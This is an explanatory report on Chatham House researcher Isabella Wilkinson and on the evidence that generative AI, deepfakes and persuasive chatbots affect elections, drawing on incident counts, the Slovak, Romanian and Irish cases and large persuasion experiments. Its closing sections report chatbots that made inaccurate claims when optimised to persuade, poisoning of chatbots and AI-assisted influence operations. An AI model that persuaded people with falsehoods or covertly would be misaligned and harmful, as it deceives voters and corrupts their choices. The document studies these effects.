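# Isabella Wilkinson on Generative AI, Disinformation and Elections

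## Wilkinson's work and Chatham House's claims about the 2024 elections

Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow at Chatham House (formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs), a policy institute in London. She works in its Digital Society Programme, mainly on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), and also studies disinformation, which is false or misleading content made or spread to deceive. Before the many national elections of 2024, journalists, researchers and officials feared that generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) would fill campaigns with convincing fakes. Chatham House published several pieces about this fear, but there is no evidence that Wilkinson wrote any of them. Her only known text that touches on the subject appeared in March 2026, has four authors and mentions elections only in passing.

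### Career and research

The Chatham House staff profile *Isabella Wilkinson* lists her subjects as the geopolitics of technology governance, new centres of decision-making power on technology, and disinformation. She previously covered cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender as a research associate in the institute's International Security Programme, and worked on the editorial team of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. She has degrees in international relations and history from the London School of Economics and in democracy and governance from Georgetown University. According to a 2024 contributor note, she also held a visiting fellowship at The Hague Program for International Cybersecurity in 2023 and was named on the 2022 "35 Under 35" list of future leaders from the Barcelona research centre CIDOB and the bank Santander.

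She is also writing a doctorate in public policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Her subject is collective action in AI governance, specifically how competing companies come to act together in the international bodies that make decisions about AI. The school lists the security of advanced AI systems as her case study. Her research bears on elections indirectly, since she studies the kind of arrangement that technology companies made in the AI Elections Accord of 2024, a joint pledge that was part of their response to the alarm over AI fakes.

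### The election year and its vocabulary

Published figures for the size of the 2024 electorate differ by a factor of two. The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, an article on the July 2024 British general election, gives a figure of about 4 billion eligible voters in more than 60 countries. PoliticsHome's *2024 will be the year of democracy* (2024) gives a figure of nearly 2 billion people heading to the polls. Neither figure is a count of ballots cast. Four billion is about half of humanity, so the larger figure probably includes everyone living in those countries, even children.

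Two events in 2023 were the main sources of the alarm. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital rights organisation, recalls that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, became the fastest-growing consumer application in history early that year. In September, a fake audio recording smeared a leading candidate in Slovakia's parliamentary election two days before the vote. He lost, and commentators speculated that the recording had decided the result. The sequence doesn't prove that the recording caused his defeat, but it gave the fear a concrete example. The Week's *How AI might influence democracy in 2024* quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, who called AI one of the "wild cards" that might "play a decisive role" in the coming votes.

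Writers on the subject use its terms loosely, but some distinctions matter for counting cases and weighing harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people spread without intending to deceive, so a forged photograph that its maker posted as disinformation becomes misinformation when someone who believes it shares it. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Deepfakes are the subset of synthetic media that realistically show a person saying or doing something they did not. The civil society alliance CIVICUS treats the two terms as synonyms in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, which would make a party's openly labelled AI illustration a deepfake. A cheapfake is made without AI, by ordinary editing or by putting a false caption on a real picture.

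An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort, often by a state, to shape opinion. Information integrity is the degree to which people can find accurate information and tell where it comes from. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is possible because people know that fakes exist. A politician can benefit from it even if nobody has faked the event.

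### What Wilkinson has written on AI and elections

No article, interview or quotation from Wilkinson about the 2024 elections was found, though she may well have discussed them at events. Her only traceable publication from the middle of that year is *From the editor* (2024), the introduction to an issue of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. It presents her interview with Will Middleton, director of the Cyber Policy Department at the British foreign ministry, about how Britain helps other countries build up their cybersecurity. *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, her article for Just Security, an American website on law and security policy, critiques the 2025 technology deal between the United States and Britain. It does not mention elections or disinformation.

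Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March, that rapid progress on global AI rules may have to wait for a crisis. The first author is Rowan Wilkinson, a research associate in the same programme as Isabella Wilkinson. Isabella Wilkinson is the third of the paper's four authors, so its claims are not hers alone.

The paper includes deepfakes in a coup scenario, in which plotters could combine automated propaganda, deepfake impersonations of national leaders and cyberattacks on state infrastructure to topple a government. It classes this as "malicious use", a category taken from the International AI Safety Report of 2025. The paper says this "could" happen, but gives no probability and cites no instance. The scenario concerns overthrowing governments rather than swaying voters.

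They are much more confident about trust. Trust in media, government and scientific institutions, they write, "has declined sharply across democracies over the past two decades". They also describe audiences that consume fundamentally different information, regulators short of money and under political pressure, and a growing tendency to treat scientific expertise as partisan. They do not list AI among these developments, and most of those two decades passed before generative AI reached the public. For the decline in trust, they cite a University of Southampton press release, but its headline concerns trust in democratic institutions, which is narrower than their claim. They focus on the effect on diplomacy, since governments that cannot agree on facts will struggle to agree on the risks of AI.

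The paper mentions elections when discussing precedents for cooperation between companies. A footnote lists the AI Elections Accord beside similar coalitions on cybersecurity and terrorism, but does not assess whether it worked. None of this is a forecast of how AI would affect a vote, so Wilkinson belongs neither with those who raised the alarm in 2023 nor with those who later called it overblown.

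### How Chatham House's published view moved

On 29 September 2023, Chatham House's magazine, *The World Today*, published *How AI could sway voters in 2024's big elections* by Helen Fitzwilliam, a freelance journalist and filmmaker. Fitzwilliam (2023) described generative AI as a new weapon that could instantly clone a candidate's voice, create a fake film or churn out bogus stories. Her article is based on interviews with people who follow disinformation in Taiwan and the United States.

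She opened with two American examples. The first was a Republican National Committee advertisement with AI-made scenes of what might follow Joe Biden's re-election, including explosions in Taipei and martial law in San Francisco. The second was a video in which Hillary Clinton seemed to endorse the Republican Ron DeSantis. Only the Clinton video is a deepfake in the strict sense, as the advertisement is synthetic media depicting an imagined future.

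The people she interviewed gave several reasons for concern. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, said generative AI had removed an obstacle for people intent on mischief, who had lacked the skill and tools. Wei-Ping Li of the Taiwan FactCheck Centre worried that AI could write the way people in Taiwan talk, without the clumsy phrasing that often gives foreign propaganda away. Carah Ong Whaley of the University of Virginia recalled that in 2020 far-right activists arranged thousands of automated calls to discourage people in minority neighbourhoods of the Midwest from voting. She said AI could extend the reach of such calls and fake the voice of a politician whom the listeners trusted.

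Carl Miller of the think tank Demos described a slower method. An operator invents an American persona with a believable online history, and chatbots use it to hold 10,000 friendly conversations at once, followed by seemingly harmless links. Once the operator controls what the targets see, a human writes the political message. The exchanges take place in little-watched parts of the internet, where no reporter or fact-checker is present to warn others.

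Very little of this had happened when Fitzwilliam wrote. Her best evidence of actual use came from the Taiwanese monitoring group Doublethink Labs. After Facebook blocked 700 fake accounts of the Chinese Communist Party, the operators had AI voices read the same texts aloud over AI-made backgrounds and posted the results on YouTube. AI made an old kind of influence operation cheaper to produce, but the article contains no evidence that it changed any votes. Fitzwilliam acknowledged this gap, writing that it was "far too early to tell" how large a role AI would play.

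In June 2024, halfway through the election year, Chatham House published *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024), a collection of nine essays by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues. Wilkinson is not among the contributors. In the foreword, Bronwen Maddox, the institute's director, mentioned the fear that falsehoods made with AI could bring elections into a state of "post-reality", but she attributed it to "some people" and did not say how far she shared it. None of the nine titles mentions elections, and the essays are mainly about who should build and govern AI.

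Chatham House's expert comment *The US election will take place in a polluted information space* (2024) made a firmer judgement on 11 September 2024, about sixty days before the US presidential election. Nothing links Wilkinson to it. The comment called the "alarmist fears of an AI-generated apocalypse" from the start of the year misplaced, and described a "trickle" of AI-made spam, deepfakes and memes instead. Yet it also called the American information space the most polluted and degraded "in living memory". It said the trickle had fed existing trends, such as personalised political advertising and the disintegration of local news.

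Most of the comment describes how researchers, journalists and campaigners became less able to track disinformation. They first lost access to data. Facebook restricted access to information about its groups and pages in 2018 and moved researchers to a tool called CrowdTangle, which closed in August 2024. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, the company began charging so much for large-scale data that researchers reported they could no longer afford it. Reddit made a similar change in 2023.

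Political and legal pressure followed. In March 2023 a congressional subcommittee led by the Republican Jim Jordan wrote to American universities asking for information on anyone who supported a "censorship regime" by advising on misinformation. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research claiming that hate speech had risen on the platform, but a court dismissed the case. In another suit, X accused the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a non-profit advertising group, of conspiring to withhold advertising revenue, and the group's parent organisation closed it before any verdict. According to the comment, researchers had become warier of speaking out.

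These losses also weaken the author's reassurance about AI, although the author does not make this connection. Researchers who cannot see inside the platforms will miss fakes, so finding few cases in 2024 is weaker evidence of a small problem than it would have been when data was free. The reassurance also came before the US election.

Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own", according to the notice in the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, and leaves responsibility with each author, so this sequence doesn't show the institute changing its mind. Fitzwilliam had not predicted an apocalypse, and the fears that the later author dismissed dated from the new year, months after her article. The larger change was that in 2023 the writers saw the danger in what new tools might produce, while by September 2024 they saw it mostly in platforms, litigants and politicians.

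### Three claims about AI and elections

Much of the disagreement about the 2024 elections comes from treating three claims as one: that AI fakes would change results, that they would erode trust, and that they would worsen older problems. A person can reject one of these and accept the others, as in the September comment.

Showing that a fake changed an election result would require evidence that it reached enough voters in a close enough race and altered how, or whether, they voted. "Misplaced" applies most clearly to the claim that a fake did this. Similarly, analysts at the Munich Security Conference called AI's impact on the 2024 elections negligible up to the time of writing, but warned against complacency.

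Trust in elections can fall even if no result changes. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* states that the worst predictions for the American election did not come true, but that misuse of deepfakes is eroding public trust in elections over time. If trust has been falling for twenty years, as Wilkinson and her co-authors hold, a further fall after 2023 does not by itself show that AI is responsible. Establishing that would require comparing people who have encountered such deepfakes, or warnings about them, with people who have not.

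The claim about older problems is the hardest to refute, because local news and access to platform data could keep deteriorating with or without AI. The September comment documents that deterioration well, but the lawsuits, the congressional letters and the closure of CrowdTangle did not depend on generative AI. The argument that AI added to the damage rests on the "trickle" of spam, deepfakes and memes, and the comment gives no figure for the size of that trickle.

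## Recorded uses of AI in elections since 2023

Several groups have tried to count the small amount of AI-made content in elections. Their totals for 2024 differ widely because each group used its own rule for what to include. None of the groups showed that AI content changed a national result. The use of AI in elections has grown since then, most visibly in the American midterms of November 2026.

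### Counts of cases in 2024

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, made one of the broadest counts of AI use in elections. Its report *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. According to an IPIE press release (2025), the researchers gathered all the political uses of generative AI that they found reported in media around the world, and a scientific panel vetted the list. Both deepfakes and AI-assisted voter targeting qualified, and a use did not have to be deceptive. CIVICUS therefore overstates the finding when it describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation.

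Four-fifths of the countries had at least one incident, and those countries averaged about five each. In 90 per cent of incidents, someone used AI to create content such as audio messages, images, videos or social media posts. Candidates and parties were responsible for 25 per cent of incidents, foreign actors for 20 per cent and other sources for 9 per cent. The remaining 46 per cent had no known source, so the foreign share could be much higher than 20 per cent.

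IPIE also classed 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful, based on how reports portrayed them rather than on measured damage. Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, said it remains difficult to measure AI's effect on a particular election.

The American magazine WIRED kept a shorter list. Its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* required that a case occur "in the wild" and that WIRED or another outlet be highly certain it involved generative AI. The magazine called the list "almost certainly an undercount". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases on the list.

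They sorted the cases by intent. They counted a fake video of a candidate saying something he never said as deceptive, but not a parody, an openly AI-translated speech or a chatbot's wrong answer to a genuine question. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages. Some of these 39 cases could still do harm, since a voter who believes a chatbot's mistake is misinformed. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics.

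Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, because falsehoods were already cheap to make and AI does not make them cheaper to distribute. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-made content in the 2024 US election.

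Their cost argument works well for single items. In January 2024, people received phone calls in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and an impersonator could have recorded the same message. The argument is weaker for operations that need thousands of items, because a few hundred dollars for each becomes expensive. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the network analysis company Graphika, found that influence operations using AI had produced content faster and on a larger scale.

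### The Alan Turing Institute's monitoring

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed a series of elections. In May 2024 it reported AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That is 17 per cent, far below IPIE's 80 per cent. The two figures are compatible because interference is a narrower category than political use, and the centre's count ended before most of the 2024 elections.

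The centre counted confirmed cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the summer elections of 2024. It found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The count excluded fakes that few people saw or that nobody could confirm as AI.

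In a fake audio clip, the British Labour politician Wes Streeting seemed to swear at a member of the public about the war in Gaza. It went viral on X hours before the polls opened and drew more than a million views, the BBC reported. Observers disagree about whether such fakes fooled anyone. Thomas Colley of King's College London wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Impact of Disinformation* (2024) that citizens had "no problem" identifying the Streeting clip as fake. The Turing centre's article in The Strategist describes confusion over whether viral fakes were authentic, as well as spikes in online harassment of the people they targeted. Neither source gives a figure for how many people believed the clip.

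Most of the viral fakes in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. Operators with possible links to Russia relied more on an older method, in which automated accounts post thousands of comments to make an opinion look popular. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories about Ukraine. Its operators often left their instructions to the chatbot in the published text, and those articles attracted little engagement.

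*How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary of the centre's findings by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that the centre found more viral AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign, though still a moderate amount. An analysis commissioned by the centre found that well-known people did more than bots to spread three prominent deepfakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and the video's spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. A second deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its ten main amplifiers included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation, all of which showed it to more people by reporting that it was fake.

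Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the centre, gave its overall conclusion to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. His submission, *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, reported "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. His reasons were that there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who saw it often agreed with it already.

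Stockwell also described harms that would not show up in election results. Deepfake pornography distressed women in British politics and may discourage others from standing. In another case, people decided a real candidate was made up because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse. A count of deepfakes would leave this case out because nobody had faked anything.

### The Slovak recording of September 2023

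Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, so its case falls outside the 2024 counts. Two days before the vote, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. But Slovakia's pre-election silence period had begun, and the law barred the media from discussing election developments. Broadcasters and newspapers could therefore do little to correct the clip as it spread widely on social media and messaging apps. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

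In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that the recording decided the election. Commentators had emphasized Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls, but De Nadal and Jančárik argue that these polls probably understated Fico's support because many of his voters distrust pollsters and refuse to answer them. Moreover, exit polls question people who have already voted, so a recording released two days earlier cannot explain why the count differed from the polls.

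The margin is another reason to doubt that the recording decided the election. Fico's Smer won about 23 per cent of the vote and Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia about 18 per cent. To produce that gap on its own, the recording would have had to make about one voter in forty switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer.

De Nadal and Jančárik also point to causes much older than the clip. Websites and social media accounts had promoted Kremlin narratives in Slovakia since at least 2010. Many Slovaks feel a historical affinity with Russia, and fatigue with the war in Ukraine had set in. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

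These conditions make it unlikely that the recording decided the election, but they don't rule out an effect. De Nadal and Jančárik acknowledge that a public that already suspected fraud was receptive to a clip about it. Nobody knows how many voters heard the recording, but it seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on the messaging app Telegram. Prominent politicians also shared it, though Fico himself stayed silent.

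### Romania's annulled presidential vote

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off was due, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election over an online campaign, though deepfakes were not the main allegation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom pollsters had given little chance, had won the first round on 24 November. On 4 December the president's office released intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had promoted Georgescu in a coordinated way, many of them dormant until shortly before the vote. The documents also described payments to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

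In their ruling, the judges objected to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, and to undeclared funding. They did not identify any specific AI-made fake that had misled voters. The main allegation was that coordinated accounts had made a candidate's real videos look more popular than they were, so that TikTok would recommend them to more people. This does not require synthetic media. AI may have helped to run the accounts or write their comments, but the released documents did not show that it was essential.

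### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The Turing centre's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), published in November, identified a wider range of misuse: financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk. It added that some political parties were making the problem worse, as were people who "poison" chatbots by planting false material in the data the chatbots draw on.

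Three days before the Irish presidential election of October 2025, a video imitating a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed a deepfake of Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, announcing her withdrawal. The video could have kept voters at home. RTÉ found similar videos, including one in which a fake presenter said that 56 per cent of the ballots coming in were spoilt. The withdrawal video had more than 30,000 views before its removal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*. Ireland's Electoral Commission asked the platforms to act that evening, through channels agreed with them beforehand. Connolly won with 914,000 first-preference votes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide*.

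In Britain, attention shifted from individual fakes to volume. Before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, PoliticsHome described a group of channels that had published more than 56,000 videos and drawn almost 1.2 billion views in 2025 alone. Foreign operators also used AI to pose as journalists. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) noted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters' personas and write the stories. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories.

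The largest recorded increase came in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks such advertising, counts advertisements generated or enhanced with AI, whether or not they deceive. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 by 4 September. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reported that the group's count reached 220 in October, with spending above $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributed 90 per cent of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

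The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact multiple. Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) complained in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that poor disclosure in political advertising hid much of what happened in 2024, so the $50,000 baseline may be too low. Disclosure was still poor in 2026, when Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blamed the poor disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

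Many of the advertisements were closer to caricature than to forged evidence. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". *Generative Propaganda* (2025) similarly found that influencers and political consultants often keep their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, to limit legal and reputational risk.

Republicans, whose side bought most of these advertisements, lost badly. Javaid (2026) stated her conclusion in her title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and noted that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Both results are weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because Talarico might have won by more without the fakes and Republicans lost races of every kind in a bad year for the party.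 Two weeks after the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness among the open questions.

### What case counts cannot show

All these trackers depend on someone noticing a case and making it public, so they miss most private messages. Researchers can search public posts on X but cannot see what people forward to each other on WhatsApp, and propagandists increasingly use such apps, as De Nadal and Jančárik point out.

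Undetected fakes are missing too. Clumsy fakes are easier to catch than good ones, so the fakes that trackers find are likely to make AI content look cruder than it is. AI-written text is especially hard to identify because it lacks giveaways such as distorted hands or odd voices. Automated detection offers limited help. In tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center ran in 2026, most chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the items themselves.

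Totals also depend on what counts as one case. Before India's 2024 election, thousands of people reported receiving deepfake videos in which local politicians from the governing party addressed them individually, according to Colley. A tracker could count this as one campaign or as thousands of videos. The same problem applies to the 56,000 videos that worried British observers.

A list of cases gives little indication of how many people saw each one. The Streeting clip and the fake Connolly bulletin each count as one case, although the clip had more than thirty times as many recorded views. View counts are also only a rough guide, because one person can watch several times, automated accounts can inflate the number, and some viewers live abroad and cannot vote.

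The Turing centre's finding of "no conclusive evidence" could mean that fakes had no effect on votes, or an effect too small to detect. Counting more cases would not resolve this, because a list of fakes does not show how the same people would have voted without them.

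## Experiments and surveys on how AI content affects voters

Experiments can compare people randomly assigned to see AI content with people who were not, a comparison that case counts lack. The largest experiments, published in 2025 and 2026, show that talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes can shift political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, although most of the shift fades within months. These experiments measured opinions, petition signatures and donations, not votes, so applying their results to an election requires further inference. Evidence about deepfakes is much more limited.

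### The case that AI's influence was overestimated

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence on the 2024 elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute and concluded that observers had overestimated AI's influence. Both had been sceptical since 2023, mainly because of older research on campaigns and the media.

Simon and Altay begin by arguing that it is hard to persuade voters in large numbers. When Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another trial, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Simon and Altay see no reason why AI-made content should do better than professional campaigns with billions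 of dollars.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising realistically shifts less than one percentage point of the vote, but point out that even this can matter a great deal in a close race. Chatbots can also answer a voter's objections, which advertisements cannot do. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots change opinions, for instance by reducing belief in conspiracy theories, but reply that the researchers paid people to take part and that reaching voters this way still costs more than ordinary campaigning.

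They next argue that a larger supply of misinformation need not mean a larger audience. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to look at it. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) supports this argument. It found that deepfake posts drew fewer views than other posts across all political leanings, and that most of the people who shared deepfakes most often had modest followings.

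An average like this can hide a few posts that spread very widely. Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent, described some to British MPs at a hearing in May, recorded in the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Modernising Elections* (2026). She said that accounts only six months old were getting millions of views for a single AI fake, and that the platforms' recommendation systems push misleading content to users. Several people had told her that "decline porn", often AI-made videos that exaggerate the decay of British cities, affected how they voted in that month's local elections. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so these reports are weak evidence of an effect, but the view counts show that some fakes reach a mass audience.

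Simon and Altay also doubt that AI will make targeting much more powerful. A campaign that wants to send each voter a different message needs detailed, current data about that voter. It must still pay to deliver the message, and voters often dislike messages that seem too personal. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* takes the opposing view, arguing that targeting has worked in a variety of settings. It says targeting was limited by the labour of profiling people and writing for each of them, and by the lack of dialogue, and that language models may remove both limits.

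The largest test supports Simon and Altay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to. On average, this increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method increased it by more than one point.

### Why finding no effect proves little

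The British Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025) contains notes from a single roundtable of 14 people, most of them academics, and is not a systematic review of the research. The participants concluded that it was "not clear" that deepfakes, or false information more broadly, had a significant impact on voting choice. The roundtable took place in March 2024, before that year's British, European and American elections, but the notes were not published until May 2025.

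The participants said clear evidence was lacking because causes are hard to attribute. To see how serious this difficulty is, suppose a deepfake moves one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other in a race split about 50-50. To detect this, researchers could divide people at random into two equal groups, show the deepfake to one, and compare how the groups vote.

The two groups would differ a little by chance anyway. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of that chance difference (its standard error) is √(0.5/*n*). By convention, researchers accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. They also want an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real effect, known as 80 per cent power. To meet both conditions, the true shift must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a shift of one percentage point, 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*)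 = 0.01, so *n* is about 39,000 and the study needs about 78,000 people in total.

A study with 1,000 people in each group would detect a one-point shift only about 7 per cent of the time and would otherwise find no significant effect. Yet a shift of that size can turn a win by 50.5 to 49.5 into a defeat by the same margin.

Real elections are harder still to study because no one randomly assigns voters to hear a recording like the Slovak one. If 10% of voters hear a fake and it sways 1% of those who hear it, the shift across the whole electorate is 0.1 percentage points. Detecting that shift by comparing whole populations would take almost four million people in each group.

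So the analysts who found no evidence that AI had changed a result in 2024 could rule out a very large effect but not a small one. That is enough to support the September 2024 Chatham House comment, which rejected fears of an "apocalypse". Very large studies can detect small effects, as the trial that showed people hundreds of advertisements did.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Chatbot experiments can detect small changes with fewer people because they measure each person's opinion on a scale before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. A control group had no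 persuasive conversation.

The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial change.

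The chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting facts, or apparent facts. Those told to give information and evidence were more persuasive than those told to use stories or moral appeals, and each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But this also made the chatbots less accurate. The researchers used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate overall, but accuracy for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on information. In the most persuasive settings, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

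The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than before. Groups other than the biggest companies can also build persuasive models. Extra training improved a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that trains such a model can leave out the safeguards that large developers build into theirs.

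Opinions about well-known candidates moved less. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, described by Vargiu and Nai, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reported that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, perhaps because fewer voters had settled views on it.

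Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate in every country, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more false claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), whereas a voter talking to a covert chatbot would not know this.

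A shift of three points on these scales is likely to change the choice only of people near the middle, so it does not mean that three voters in a hundred change sides. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 still prefers Trump. On policy questions, though, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that 48 per cent of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to a chatbot. Human persuaders converted between 24 and 34 per cent.

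Those humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat professional canvassers by 5.9. Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

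In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions a second time. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If elections work the same way, a campaign would gain most from conversations held shortly before the vote or repeated often.

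Chatbots can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But signing a petition at the end of a chat takes much less effort than voting weeks later. In the contest with human persuaders, chatbots also raised more money for charity than canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

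### How conversation differs from a fake video

A deepfake usually makes one false claim and works only if viewers believe it. If it circulates publicly, the victim can deny it, journalists can debunk it and researchers can record it. A chatbot can instead answer each person's doubts in private with dozens of claims, most of them true, and may change a vote without producing a fake that fact-checkers could expose.

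People have difficulty checking what a persuader tells them in conversation. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Interaction itself also seems to increase persuasion. In the 2025 British experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, so the benefit may depend on the model and on how the conversation runs.

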